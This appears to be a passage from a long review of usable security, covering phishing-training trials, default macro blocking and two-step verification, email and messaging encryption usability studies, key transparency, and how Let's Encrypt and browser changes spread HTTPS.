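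During the last five months of the study, staff sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. About a third of all reports were mistaken, but software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. Reports can't help people who have already clicked, but they let the company remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

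Defenders of training argue that it builds this habit of reporting, which click rates don't measure. Some of the people Caputo and colleagues interviewed said that the exercises had made them more alert and that they had since sent other suspicious emails to the security office. But the researchers concluded that their lessons had not increased reporting overall. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so the question is still fairly open.

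No filter catches everything, which is another argument for training. Blair and colleagues call the user "the final defender", someone a well-crafted attack can still deceive. But training may be weakest against those attacks. On the vacation email, the most successful one at UC San Diego Health, the control group's click rate was 31.0% and the training groups' rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. On a much less convincing email about a login problem, training cut the click rate from 3.4% to about 1%.

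Employers may also have little choice about training staff. US health authorities recommend monthly phishing exercises for medium and large healthcare organisations, and Ho and colleagues report that organisations train staff partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. Parkin (2025), in *When User Needs Meet Power*, also says regulation has driven companies to adopt user training. Companies have good reason to run exercises that the law requires, but the requirement doesn't show that the exercises work.

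Parkin also explains that a good idea from research can get worse in practice because the people with the power to adopt it have other priorities and keep the parts that suit them. A security manager may lack the skills or money for training tailored to particular staff, and vendors may not sell it. The 2011 trial is a mild example, since the managers dropped PhishGuru's comic strip and its monthly schedule before the first email went out.

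### Herley's cost-benefit argument

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) asked whether security advice would be worth following even if it worked. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If the total time spent is worth more than the total harm to victims, people are right to ignore the advice.

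Herley started with an estimate from his own earlier work that Americans lost $60 million a year to phishing. That is about 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults, or about 2.7 minutes of time at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour (Herley gives 2.6). If following advice takes longer than that each year, the time is worth more than the money the advice could save, even if it stops every attack.

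He then did the calculation using only time. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, the average loss is 0.0037 × 10 × 60, or 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. The advice therefore takes up 164 times as much of users' time as the attacks do.

Advice that halved the risk would have to take less than 0.18 seconds a day. Herley gives 0.36 seconds, which is the limit for advice that removes the risk completely.

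The result depends on uncertain figures. Blair and colleagues cite an estimate by Gartner, a research firm, that phishing cost Americans $3.2 billion in 2007, more than fifty times Herley's figure. That comes to almost $18 per online adult, or about 147 minutes at the minimum wage. Checking addresses for a minute a day would still take about two and a half times that long, but 20 seconds a day would be worthwhile if it stopped every attack. The minute a day is also Herley's assumption. Someone who glances at the address only before typing a password might spend three seconds a day, or 18 minutes a year. That is about eight times the clean-up time in his calculation, but far less than the 147 minutes based on Gartner's estimate.

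Herley's argument that security advice isn't worth the user's trouble is weakest for employees. He was writing about consumers, whose banks usually refund stolen money. At a hospital, one employee's click can expose thousands of patients' records. Following the advice may still not be worth the trouble to the employee, but the employer has to count the harm to everyone else.

Herley thought education would be more worthwhile if it reached only the people at risk, and he gave PhishGuru as an example. The later trials weakened the case for such targeting, because whether someone clicks on one phishing email is a poor predictor of whether they will fall for the next.

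### Changes that ask little of users

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in documents from the internet and remove the button that let people enable them. Phishing emails had commonly told people to press this button, and three of the eight emails in Lain and colleagues' trial depended on this step. Microsoft paused the change in July after customers complained and resumed it later that month. The change caused problems for some businesses that relied on macros in files they had downloaded.

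Proofpoint reported in July 2022 that attackers' use of attachments with macros had fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The drop is weak evidence that people were safer. Most of it was measured before the new default block on macros reached most users, so attackers were probably reacting to the announcement and to an earlier restriction on an older type of Excel macro. They also switched to other kinds of file, whose use rose sharply over the same months. The figures show that attackers expected the block to work, but they don't measure how many infections it prevented.

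In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification by default, so that anyone logging in with their password might also have to confirm the attempt on their phone. In February 2022 Google reported that it had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half.

That figure measures actual harm, unlike the click rates in the training trials. But Google did not report a randomised control group, and it started with accounts that already had suitable recovery details, so the result might not hold for everyone. The figure also covers all break-ins, including those that used leaked passwords. Some phishing sites get round two-step verification by asking for the code and passing it on immediately, which security keys prevent.

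Few studies compare training with a technical change in the same group of people. Lain and colleagues' trial comes closest, but its technical measure was a warning that staff still had to notice and obey. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on hardware login devices, or on password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. They tested neither, and they note that both have usability problems.

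## End-to-end encryption moves from email to messaging apps, 2013 to 2026

In the 2010s researchers tried to make email encryption nearly as effortless as default macro blocking, which protects even people who don't know what a macro is. They built some tools that people liked, but ordinary email stayed unencrypted. Meanwhile, messaging apps began encrypting the conversations of more than a billion people without users having to do anything.

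### A modern PGP tool

Mailvelope, a browser extension, added PGP to webmail services such as Gmail, and its users had rated it 4.6 out of 5 on Chrome's extension store. *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested it on ten pairs of friends, all students. One friend had to send the other invented tax details, and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. They sat in separate rooms and could contact each other however they liked. The sender also had to get the friend started with encryption, whereas in the 1999 study of PGP 5.0 the experimenters had played the recipients and already had keys.

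One of the ten pairs managed to exchange encrypted email using Mailvelope, after 45 minutes. It was the only pair in which someone had previously learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, which was also the most common mistake in 1999. In two pairs, the recipient did not realise they needed Mailvelope to read the message. One participant sent his friend his private key and its password. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

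With one success in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and people older or more technical than these students might do better or worse. But 16 years of interface work had not cleared up the confusion about whose key to use.

### Manual and automatic encryption

The same group, at Brigham Young University, had also built Private Webmail, a tool that managed keys for its users. A key server could work out anyone's public key from their email address, so a sender could encrypt a message to someone who had never used the tool without waiting for them to set it up. The recipient then proved that they controlled the address, and the server gave them the matching private key. The drawback was that the server could produce every user's private key.

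The first tests appeared in *Confused Johnny* (2013). Participants found Private Webmail easy to use, but about a tenth of them accidentally sent a sensitive email unencrypted, and some hesitated to trust it because the encryption was fast and invisible. Other participants used a desktop program that showed them the scrambled text and had them send it themselves. They made fewer mistakes and understood the protection better, which suggested that people need to see encryption happen.

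However, the two programs differed in many other ways. *Private Webmail 2.0* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) compared two versions of an improved tool that differed only in whether users saw the encrypted text before sending it. Tests on 51 people found no advantage for the manual version, which showed the encrypted text.

Both versions gave users more feedback than the 2013 tool. For each recipient, the program paused for three quarters of a second and displayed a message such as "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com". The pause had no technical purpose. The ordinary "Send" button now read "Send unencrypted", and short tutorials appeared beside the relevant part of the screen. Participants made six mistakes in 306 tasks, or 2%. The changes were tested together, so the study doesn't show which of them helped, but the problem in 2013 seems to have been missing feedback, as it was with PGP 9,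 rather than automation. On a standard usability questionnaire with a scale of 0 to 100, the new tool scored 80.0, while Mailvelope had scored 34.5.

*A Comparative Usability Study of Key Management in Secure Email* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of handling keys behind the same interface, with 47 pairs of participants. The three were shared passwords, a public directory of keys that users made themselves, and a key server like Private Webmail's. Participants rated all three versions well and the key server highest. Many preferred the key server even after learning that keys made on their own computers would protect them against stronger attackers, because with it they could write to a friend immediately.

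A good interface made encrypted email usable in the laboratory. In everyday use, the sender and recipient would both still have had to install an add-on, which ordinary email doesn't require.

### Why ordinary email stayed unencrypted

*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* also uses the university's records to measure how often users signed their email. They signed 2.8% of messages, nearly 50 times as many as they encrypted. Signing doesn't require the recipient's key, so this gap would be expected if obtaining keys was a serious obstacle to encryption. But even S/MIME users who already had each other's keys seldom encrypted, so there were other obstacles too.

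Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a review of secure email, attribute the failure of encrypted email to conflicting interests among the people and companies involved. Mail providers want to read incoming messages to filter out spam and malware. Many users want to search years of old mail. Email is also an open system, in which anyone can write to anyone using any program, so no company can make everybody encrypt. By 2021, some of PGP's best-known supporters, including its creator, Phil Zimmermann, had given up on it. Clark and colleagues still think email needs better protection, because people use it for long messages, attachments and records that don't suit a chat app.

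The developers of Sequoia-PGP, a newer PGP program, blame a lack of money. *Yes, We Want Cryptographic Protection for Email* (2021) compares the $50 million that the messaging app Signal had received from one of WhatsApp's founders with the $50,000 a year that the main donors to GnuPG, the free PGP-compatible program, had pledged. That would barely pay for maintenance, let alone user research. The comparison is fair but limited, because the gift to Signal came in 2018, two years after WhatsApp had encrypted everyone's messages, and a richer GnuPG would still have had no control over other companies' mail programs.

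### What Signal and WhatsApp changed

Signal is a free app for encrypted messages and calls. Its developers, then called Open Whisper Systems, also wrote the Signal Protocol, the set of rules by which the app encrypts. WhatsApp adopted the protocol over about a year and finished in April 2016. A message from Bob to Alice now goes through these steps:

1. When Alice installs the app, it makes her key pairs without asking her anything.
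2. The app sends her public keys to the company's server and keeps the private keys on her phone. WhatsApp (2016) describes how these include a batch of keys for one use each, which the app replaces as they run out.
3. When Bob writes to Alice, his app fetches her public keys from the server. Her phone can be switched off, because the keys are already there.
4. Bob's app encrypts the message. He sees no "Encrypt" button.
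5. Alice's app decrypts it.

A newcomer to PGP 5.0 had to make and share a key by hand. Until then, nobody could send them encrypted mail, a problem called the "Public Key Deadlock". Messaging apps that make a key for each user at sign-up avoid this problem.

WhatsApp also had to stop people from sending unencrypted messages, but during the changeover some people still had old versions that could not encrypt. According to Open Whisper Systems founder Moxie Marlinspike (moxie0, 2016), in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*, once a user's app had learned that a contact's app could encrypt, it refused to send that contact anything unencrypted, even if the contact later went back to an old version. Otherwise an attacker could have pretended that the contact's app was out of date. WhatsApp could also remove the unencrypted mode entirely by making old versions expire, which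 nobody can do with all the world's email programs.

In return, users gave up control over keys. Bob gets Alice's key from the company's server, and if the server has been hacked or the company is dishonest, he may get an attacker's key under her name. The attacker can then read his message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. Key continuity, the method Garfinkel tested for email, would at least detect a changed key, but keys also change whenever people get a new phone. WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute, almost all presumably innocent, and it notified users of a contact's new key only if they had turned that option on.

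### Comparing safety numbers

The apps' first protection against false keys was a number calculated from both people's public keys. Signal calls it a safety number and WhatsApp calls it a security code. If Alice and Bob see the same 60 digits, neither has a false key. They can compare by reading the digits aloud or scanning a QR code from each other's phones. Marlinspike chose digits over words or letters because WhatsApp's users speak many languages, all of which have numerals.

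People did badly at comparing keys. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues staged an attack on 28 Signal users, most of whom failed to compare the keys correctly. For *Is That You, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues asked 36 pairs of people to make sure they were really talking to each other on WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. Of those told only about the threat, 14% found and completed the check. When the instructions also explained why the check mattered, 79% did, but it took them a long time. Ordinary users have no researcher to explain the check and ask them to do it, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* says that "almost nobody" compared the numbers, though it gives no data.

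The number of comparisons needed in a large group is also discouraging. Meta (2023), the company that owns WhatsApp, gives the example of a group chat with 100 members. Each pair has its own code, so a complete check takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950 comparisons. When one member buys a new phone, the group has to repeat 99 of them.

### Key transparency

Key transparency lets messaging apps do most of the checking of users' encryption keys. CONIKS, a 2015 design by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, developed the idea, and WhatsApp launched a version in 2023. Apple added an opt-in version to iMessage later that year. Meta (2025) added it to Messenger, and Signal introduced its own in August 2026.

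The service keeps a record of every public key it has ever listed for each account, and can add entries but not change or remove old ones. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares Signal's version to a ledger in permanent marker. To give Bob a false key for Alice, an attacker has to get that key into the record. Alice's app regularly looks up her entry and compares it with her real keys, so it can spot the false one. Alice doesn't have to meet Bob or even know that he has written to her.

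Searching such a ledger page by page would take far too long, so Signal publishes an index with each new page, listing everyone entered so far. Bob's app checks whether Alice is in the index at the middle of the ledger, which rules out half of the pages, and then does the same with the remaining half. Even with a billion pages, it checks at most about 30. Alice's app follows the same route, so it checks the pages that Bob's app relied on.

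A dishonest service could still show Alice the true ledger and Bob a false one. To prevent this, outside auditors follow the ledger as it grows and sign a short code that summarises its contents. They sign only one version. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that audits Signal's ledger without pay, explains that the app checks for signatures from the firm itself, the internet company Cloudflare and Signal. The signatures may be up to seven days old, so a completely dishonest service could show people different ledgers for at most a week before their apps began to warn them. Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's ledger.

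The auditors make sure that everyone sees the same key for Alice, but they can't tell whether it is hers. If an attacker adds a false key and restores the real one soon afterwards, Bob's app has to check again later to detect that the key has changed twice. On Signal, Bob has to start the check himself, from the screen that shows the safety number. The check doesn't work for contacts whose phone number he doesn't have, and it can't detect someone who has taken over Alice's whole account.

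If Signal finds an unexpected key, it displays a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable for your device", but the same message can appear for harmless reasons. Browser users learned to dismiss certificate warnings that were just as ambiguous. When they launched these systems, neither Meta nor Signal reported that anyone had used a false key against their users. Yen calls the attack very advanced and unlikely. The main benefit may be deterrence, since a company that handed out false keys would leave permanent evidence.

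### How much usability research contributed

Researchers had shown that people couldn't manage encryption keys, but there is little evidence that this research led messaging apps to manage keys for their users. Marlinspike wrote that the protocol should make encryption "as seamless as possible" and gave usability reasons for using digits, but his announcement cites no user study. It also doesn't mention Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance, another likely influence on companies at the time.

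Users' own choices don't explain the change either. In *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma, Sasse and colleagues (2017) interviewed 60 people and found that they chose the apps their contacts used. The vast majority did not understand end-to-end encryption, so it gave them little reason to switch. The researchers concluded that the main obstacles, more than poor usability, were that users were scattered across different apps and that those apps could not exchange messages. Interviews can't establish how much each factor matters, and a clumsy app would never have attracted everyone's contacts. But the finding fits what happened in 2016, when about a billion people who already used WhatsApp for other reasons got encryption in a software update.

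The decision therefore belonged to a company that controlled the app, the server and the list of keys. Research may have influenced the people who made it, but encryption reached users through default settings and the company's control of its platform.

Research had a clearer influence on key transparency. Meta says that checking a long code is "cumbersome" and that WhatsApp's system builds on CONIKS and two later academic designs. These are cryptographic designs, but their purpose was to remove a task that people had failed at. Edward Felten, who helped design CONIKS, had also co-written the 2006 study of the activist organisation where Jenny worked.

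### Opt-in and default encryption at Meta

Meta's apps offer a rough comparison of defaults, because WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram have all used the Signal Protocol.

| Service | How people got encryption | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Default from 2016 | On for everyone |
| Messenger, one-to-one | Opt-in from 2016, default from December 2023 | On by default |
| Messenger, groups | Meta was testing it in 2023 | Still not delivered in May |
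| Instagram | Opt-in for each chat, in some areas | Removed in May |

Messenger's opt-in end-to-end encryption was called Secret Conversations. Making encryption the default took years of engineering, which Meta (2023) describes. People expected to find their old messages on any device they logged in from, so Meta had to find a way to store those messages on its servers without being able to read them. It also had to rebuild features that had relied on the server seeing the text, and let people search for stickers without revealing who was searching. The change began rolling out to a service with a billion users, according to the World Economic Forum's *Meta rolls out default end-to-end encryption for its 1 billion users* (2023). Problems with stored messages continued, and Meta (2026) announced a new method to stop people losing their history when they lost a phone or stayed away for a long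 time. An opt-in feature can leave such problems unsolved, because people who dislike the result can switch it off.

Engineering caused only part of the delay. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* reports that police and some child-safety groups had long objected that encryption makes it harder to catch people who prey on children. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified at a New Mexico trial that safety issues were a large part of why encrypting Messenger took so long.

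Unlike WhatsApp, Instagram never made end-to-end encryption the default. Meta withdrew the optional version on 8 May 2026, and a spokesperson said that "very few people were opting in". EFF replied that turning it on took four steps and that few people knew about it. Sifaoui (2026) likewise argues in *Built to fail* that low use was to be expected from an optional feature available only in some regions. Low use therefore doesn't establish whether people wanted private messages, and Meta did not say how many users had been offered the choice.

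The removal was still in effect in late November, when GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) mentioned it while discussing a new Meta app. Meta's spokesperson had said that anyone who wanted encrypted messages could easily use WhatsApp. For people who choose an app because their contacts use it, that works only if their contacts switch too.

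## Automated certificates and the spread of HTTPS, 2014 to 2026

WhatsApp could encrypt everyone's messages because it controlled both the app and the server, but no company controls the web in that way. Browsers have always handled their side of HTTPS without the visitor's help, but whoever ran a website had to obtain a certificate and set up the encryption. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 55% and 70% of browser page loads were still unencrypted in 2015.

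Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically. It announced its plans in November 2014 and opened to the public in December 2015. A nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), runs it. Peter Eckersley of EFF was one of the founders of Let's Encrypt.

### Getting a certificate by hand

Before Let's Encrypt, an administrator had to choose and pay a certificate authority. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name. The administrator then made a key pair and a certificate signing request, a block of text containing the public key and the domain name. After proving control of the domain and waiting, sometimes for days, they had to install the certificate and edit the server's settings. A year or so later the certificate expired and they had to do it all again. About 20% of trusted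 certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

Price was only part of the problem. A company called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but administrators still had to set them up by hand. StartCom also charged to cancel a certificate, which caused trouble when a serious bug called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace theirs.

In December 2015, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues watched 28 computer science students try to set up HTTPS on Apache, the most common web server program, securely enough to pass an audit (*I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, 2017). Each student had two hours. The students had scored highest on a test of server knowledge, and 17 had already worked as administrators. They got their certificates from a fictional certificate authority through a very simple web page, which made this step easier than in real life.

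Four of the 28 had no working setup by the end. Krombholz and colleagues graded the other 24 with a widely used online test. Six got an A or A-minus, 16 a B and two a C. (Their text gives 15 Bs, but their table lists 16.) Nearly all the Bs were due to students leaving out the intermediate certificates, a mistake that also causes many of Chrome's certificate errors on Android.

Fourteen students entered the wrong domain name in the "common name" field of their signing request. Six made a self-signed certificate and tried to upload it instead of the request. The students copied their choice of encryption algorithms from online guides, which often contradicted one another, and visited 60 websites on average. All but six found Apache's configuration files confusing. One participant, who never got HTTPS working, said, "I have absolutely no idea what I'm doing."

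Krombholz and colleagues call poor usability "by far the main reason" for weak setups. Their experiment is good evidence that capable people make these mistakes, but it can't show how much of the weakness on real websites comes from them. The seven security auditors they interviewed often saw similar setups in companies, and also blamed lack of time and fear of locking out visitors with old browsers. The experiment covered only the first installation, so it didn't test whether people forget to renew certificates.

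### How ACME works

Let's Encrypt replaced most of this work with ACME, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment. ACME is a set of rules by which a program on a web server, called a client, gets certificates from an authority. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the final version in 2019 as *RFC 8555*. Aas and colleagues describe the usual exchange:

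1. The client makes an account key pair and registers the public key with the authority. It signs its later requests with the private key, so the authority knows they come from the same account.
2. The client sends an order listing the domain names it wants on the certificate.
3. For each name, the authority sends a random value and a choice of challenges.
4. The client completes one of them. In the commonest, it puts a file containing the random value at a set address on the website. In another, it adds the value to the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell computers where to find the site.
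5. The authority looks up the file or record. Someone who doesn't control the domain normally can't put it there.
6. The client sends a signing request with the website's own public key, and the authority issues the certificate.
7. The client installs the certificate. Before it expires, the client orders a new one in the same way.

The administrator only has to install the client and start it. EFF wrote a popular one, Certbot, which also edits the web server's settings.

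Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, a lifetime Aas and colleagues chose partly to push people to automate renewal. Few administrators want to renew certificates by hand every quarter, but those whose systems can't run a client still can. A short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen private key, which matters because some browsers don't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate.

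Automation also meant ISRG could afford to give certificates away, because no employee had to check applications. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018. Free certificates made automation more useful, because renewals didn't fail when someone's credit card expired.

Let's Encrypt also avoided a deadlock like the one that held back PGP. DANE, an earlier scheme for authenticating websites, needed both browser makers and website operators to make changes, and neither group had a reason to go first. Existing browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for it.

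### Certbot compared with the manual method

In *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019), 31 computer science students set up HTTPS twice, once with Certbot and once by hand. About half used Certbot first. Unlike the 2017 experiment, this one did not select the most skilled students.

With Certbot, 28 of the 31 participants succeeded, compared with 16 by hand. All 16 who succeeded by hand also succeeded with Certbot, and they took a median of 18 minutes with it and 65 minutes without it. Participants had more time for the manual method, three hours instead of two.

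Cryptography caused hardly any of the failures. All 29 participants who reached the signing request step of the manual task completed it, helped by a website that gave them commands to copy. People failed at ordinary server work, such as publishing the file that proved they controlled the domain (three participants) or restarting Apache after editing its settings (four). Tiefenau and colleagues suggest that usable security researchers may have spent much of their effort on the less important steps. That warning is fair for studies of administrators, but it applies less to PGP, whose users failed because they misunderstood the keys.

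Many sites use both "example.com" and "www.example.com", and a certificate has to list both. Thirteen of the 28 successful Certbot users listed only one, because Certbot did not suggest the other. Visitors who typed the missing address would have seen a certificate warning. Manual users mostly avoided leaving out an address. Participants also rated Certbot as less transparent, and one compared it to a black box, though none of them turned on its detailed output.

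The participants were students, not professional administrators, and the more experienced ones gained less. Six of the seven who had configured at least six web servers succeeded with both methods. Two earlier experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, with 19 participants in total, had given conflicting results.

EFF also tested Certbot with seven volunteers over video chat and with visitors to its table at a hacker conference in 2018. By then Let's Encrypt was already the largest certificate authority, so these studies help explain its success but did not cause it. Its founders believed that HTTPS was too hard for administrators to use, and they designed the service around that belief before anyone had run a controlled comparison.

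### The growth of HTTPS

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) used telemetry from Chrome and Firefox to show that most desktop browsing was over HTTPS by February 2017. The share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016. However, half of the top websites still used unencrypted pages by default, and most small sites did not support HTTPS.

The percentage of browsing that uses HTTPS depends on what is counted. Suppose someone opens nine unencrypted search results from Google, which uses HTTPS. If each result opens in a new tab, one page load in ten is encrypted. If the person uses a single tab and goes back to Google between results, half are. Felt and colleagues therefore also measured how long people spent looking at encrypted and unencrypted pages.

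By 2019, between 72% and 95% of Chrome's page loads were encrypted, depending on the operating system. Google said in October 2025 that the share had reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and had barely grown since. Let's Encrypt, which uses Firefox telemetry, put the worldwide share at around 80% in late 2025. The two browsers have different users and count page loads differently, so both figures could be right. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and by late 2025 it sometimes issued ten million in a day.

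### Separating the causes

While Let's Encrypt was growing, several other changes also gave websites reasons to adopt HTTPS. In 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results. Browsers stopped letting unencrypted pages use certain features, such as detecting the visitor's location. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords, and in July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". The US government ordered its agencies to use HTTPS. Nobody introduced any of these changes as a randomised experiment across websites, so the evidence for each one's effect is indirect.

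Let's Encrypt can explain much of the growth in encrypted websites but directly explains little of the growth in encrypted page loads. In January 2019 it had issued 57% of all valid certificates, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of the connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Most traffic goes to a few large sites, which could afford certificates and had staff to install them. Felt and colleagues say that many large sites switched after news of widespread surveillance and tampering.

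Aas and colleagues recorded the certificate authority used by each of about 141,000 websites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019.

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 14% in the 13 months to February 2017, and then by 38% in the next 11 months. The password warnings of early 2017 may have sped up the decline by pushing site owners to act, but Let's Encrypt was also becoming easier to use.

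Aas and colleagues also found that 75% of the long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously used another authority. If that holds for the 30,229 sites in the table, only about 7,600 of them first adopted HTTPS through Let's Encrypt, while the number without HTTPS fell by about 36,000. The estimate is rough because the paper applies the 75% to a group of 94,000 sites, which does not match its own chart. It still suggests that cheap, easy certificates were not the main reason popular sites switched.

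Hosting companies often switched on HTTPS for small websites. Around 200 of these companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services by 2019. The largest of those that switched on HTTPS for every customer accounted for 34% of the domain names on Let's Encrypt certificates. Search rankings and browser labels can't have influenced the owners of these sites, who made no decision, but may have influenced the hosting companies. Free certificates were probably essential. Squarespace, a website-building service, had 4.9 million domains. At $69 each, the lowest 2015 price among the five largest sellers, certificates for those domains would have cost about $338 million a year before any bulk discount.

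The 2017 warnings applied only to pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, so researchers could get better evidence about the labels by comparing sites that had such pages with similar sites that did not, before and after the change. They could test the effect of automation in a similar way, using the dates when hosting companies switched on HTTPS. The effect of search ranking is harder to isolate because Google applied its preference to every site at once, but Google called it "a very lightweight signal".

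The causes also reinforced one another. Chrome could hardly have labelled every small site "Not secure" if owners had needed to pay $178 a year to remove the label. Let's Encrypt may have affected traffic most by making the browsers' pressure acceptable, and counting its certificates would not measure that effect.

### What browsers stopped showing

When most sites lacked HTTPS, browsers marked the encrypted ones. If a business had passed a background check to get an "extended-validation" certificate, browsers also displayed its name, though an early experiment had found that showing the name did not protect people from phishing.

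Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether the company names shown in Chrome's address bar affected people's normal browsing. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the names from a random 1% of users and kept them for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. If the names protected people, those who no longer saw them should have been more cautious about entering data or staying on the page. Thompson and colleagues found no significant change in most of the behaviour they measured, which included submitting forms, filling in saved card details and downloading files. However, people who saw the names opened the panel with details about the site more often.

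Because the experiment imitated a perfect copy of a genuine site, it could not show whether a missing company name would make someone look more closely at a suspicious web address. But the names were meant to help when the address did not. Defenders of the certificates replied that Chrome had kept changing how it displayed the name and had never taught anyone what it meant. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, which explains the decision to remove the name, concedes that no single study proves it could never work.

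In August 2019 O'Brien announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome 77 would move the name into the panel behind the lock icon. Firefox made a similar change, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* (2019), and Apple had already removed the name from Safari.

People did notice the lock icon, but they took it to mean more than that the connection was encrypted. *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA* (Krombholz, Busse and colleagues, 2020) found that most of its participants confused encryption with proof of a site's identity. Google reported that only 11% of participants in its 2021 study understood exactly what the lock meant. In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the lock on desktop computers with a neutral settings icon.

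The slides for Thompson and colleagues' talk illustrate the idea behind these changes with a car dashboard, which has a light for engine trouble but none for a healthy engine. Chrome now treats encrypted pages as normal and marks unencrypted ones.

In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would by default ask permission before opening a public website without HTTPS, which had been an optional setting since 2021. Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, shows a warning that the user can dismiss. It doesn't keep warning people about sites they visit regularly. The default excludes addresses on private networks, such as a home router's settings page, because devices on those networks can't easily get certificates. Google planned to turn on the default for people using Chrome's "Enhanced Safe Browsing" setting in April 2026, with Chrome 147, and for everyone else in October 2026, with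 Chrome 154.

Google expected the typical user to see less than one of these warnings a week. Each will be accurate, since the page is unencrypted, but very few will coincide with an attack. People may therefore learn to dismiss them, as they did with certificate warnings. The spread of HTTPS has reduced that risk by making the warnings rare.

### Certificates that last 47 days

Let's Encrypt used short certificate lifetimes to encourage its users to automate. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, is now putting the same pressure on all certificate users. In April 2025 it adopted Apple's proposal to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages, with no votes against.

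| From | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

An organisation with 100 certificates could renew each about once a year under the old limit. With a limit of 47 days, it will have to make at least 777 renewals a year. At 65 minutes each, the median for the manual method in Tiefenau and colleagues' experiment, that would take about 840 hours, or nearly half a full-time job. An experienced administrator would be quicker, but few employers would want to pay for work that a program can do. Renewal will be hardest to automate for older appliances and business systems that cannot run an ACME client.

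Let's Encrypt plans to cut the standard lifetime of its certificates from 90 days to 45 by 2028, and since January 2026 it has offered certificates that last about six days to anyone who requests them. Expiry rates from 2019 suggest that automated renewal can keep up with shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt certificates already had much shorter lifetimes than most that year, yet 2.2% of popular sites using them had let one expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

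### Phishing sites and dependence on one issuer

The most frequent complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it gives certificates to criminals. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, many with Let's Encrypt certificates. Some critics want certificate authorities to refuse certificates to these sites or revoke them. Aas and colleagues reply that an authority checks a domain name only briefly and does not know what the site will later contain. It can also act only against a whole domain, while a browser can block a single page. Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but stopped.

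Their argument is sound as a division of labour, since browsers already warn about phishing pages. But it depends on people not taking encryption as a sign that a site is trustworthy, and browsers kept displaying a lock for years after free certificates made it easy for impostors to have one on their sites.

An attacker who can divert internet traffic near a website may be able to pass ACME's check for control of the site and get a certificate in its name. Let's Encrypt now runs this check from several places on the internet at once, which makes such an attack harder but does not rule it out.

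Another worry is that so much of the web relies on one organisation, Let's Encrypt. In 2019 nearly all of the 792,000 certified domains under Iran's national suffix, .ir, used it. It was one of the few authorities that would serve them, and it has to follow American sanctions law. In early 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had made it skip part of a required check for about three million certificates. The industry's rules gave it five days to cancel them all. It cancelled about 1.7 million and left more than a million in place, because their sites had not yet replaced them and visitors would have seen certificate warnings.

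Other certificate authorities now support ACME too, some for free, so a website can change issuer without changing how it gets certificates. Caddy, a web server that turns on HTTPS by default, automatically tries a second authority if the first fails. On most other servers, an administrator has to set up the alternative in advance.

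## Security keys and passkeys, 2011 to 2026

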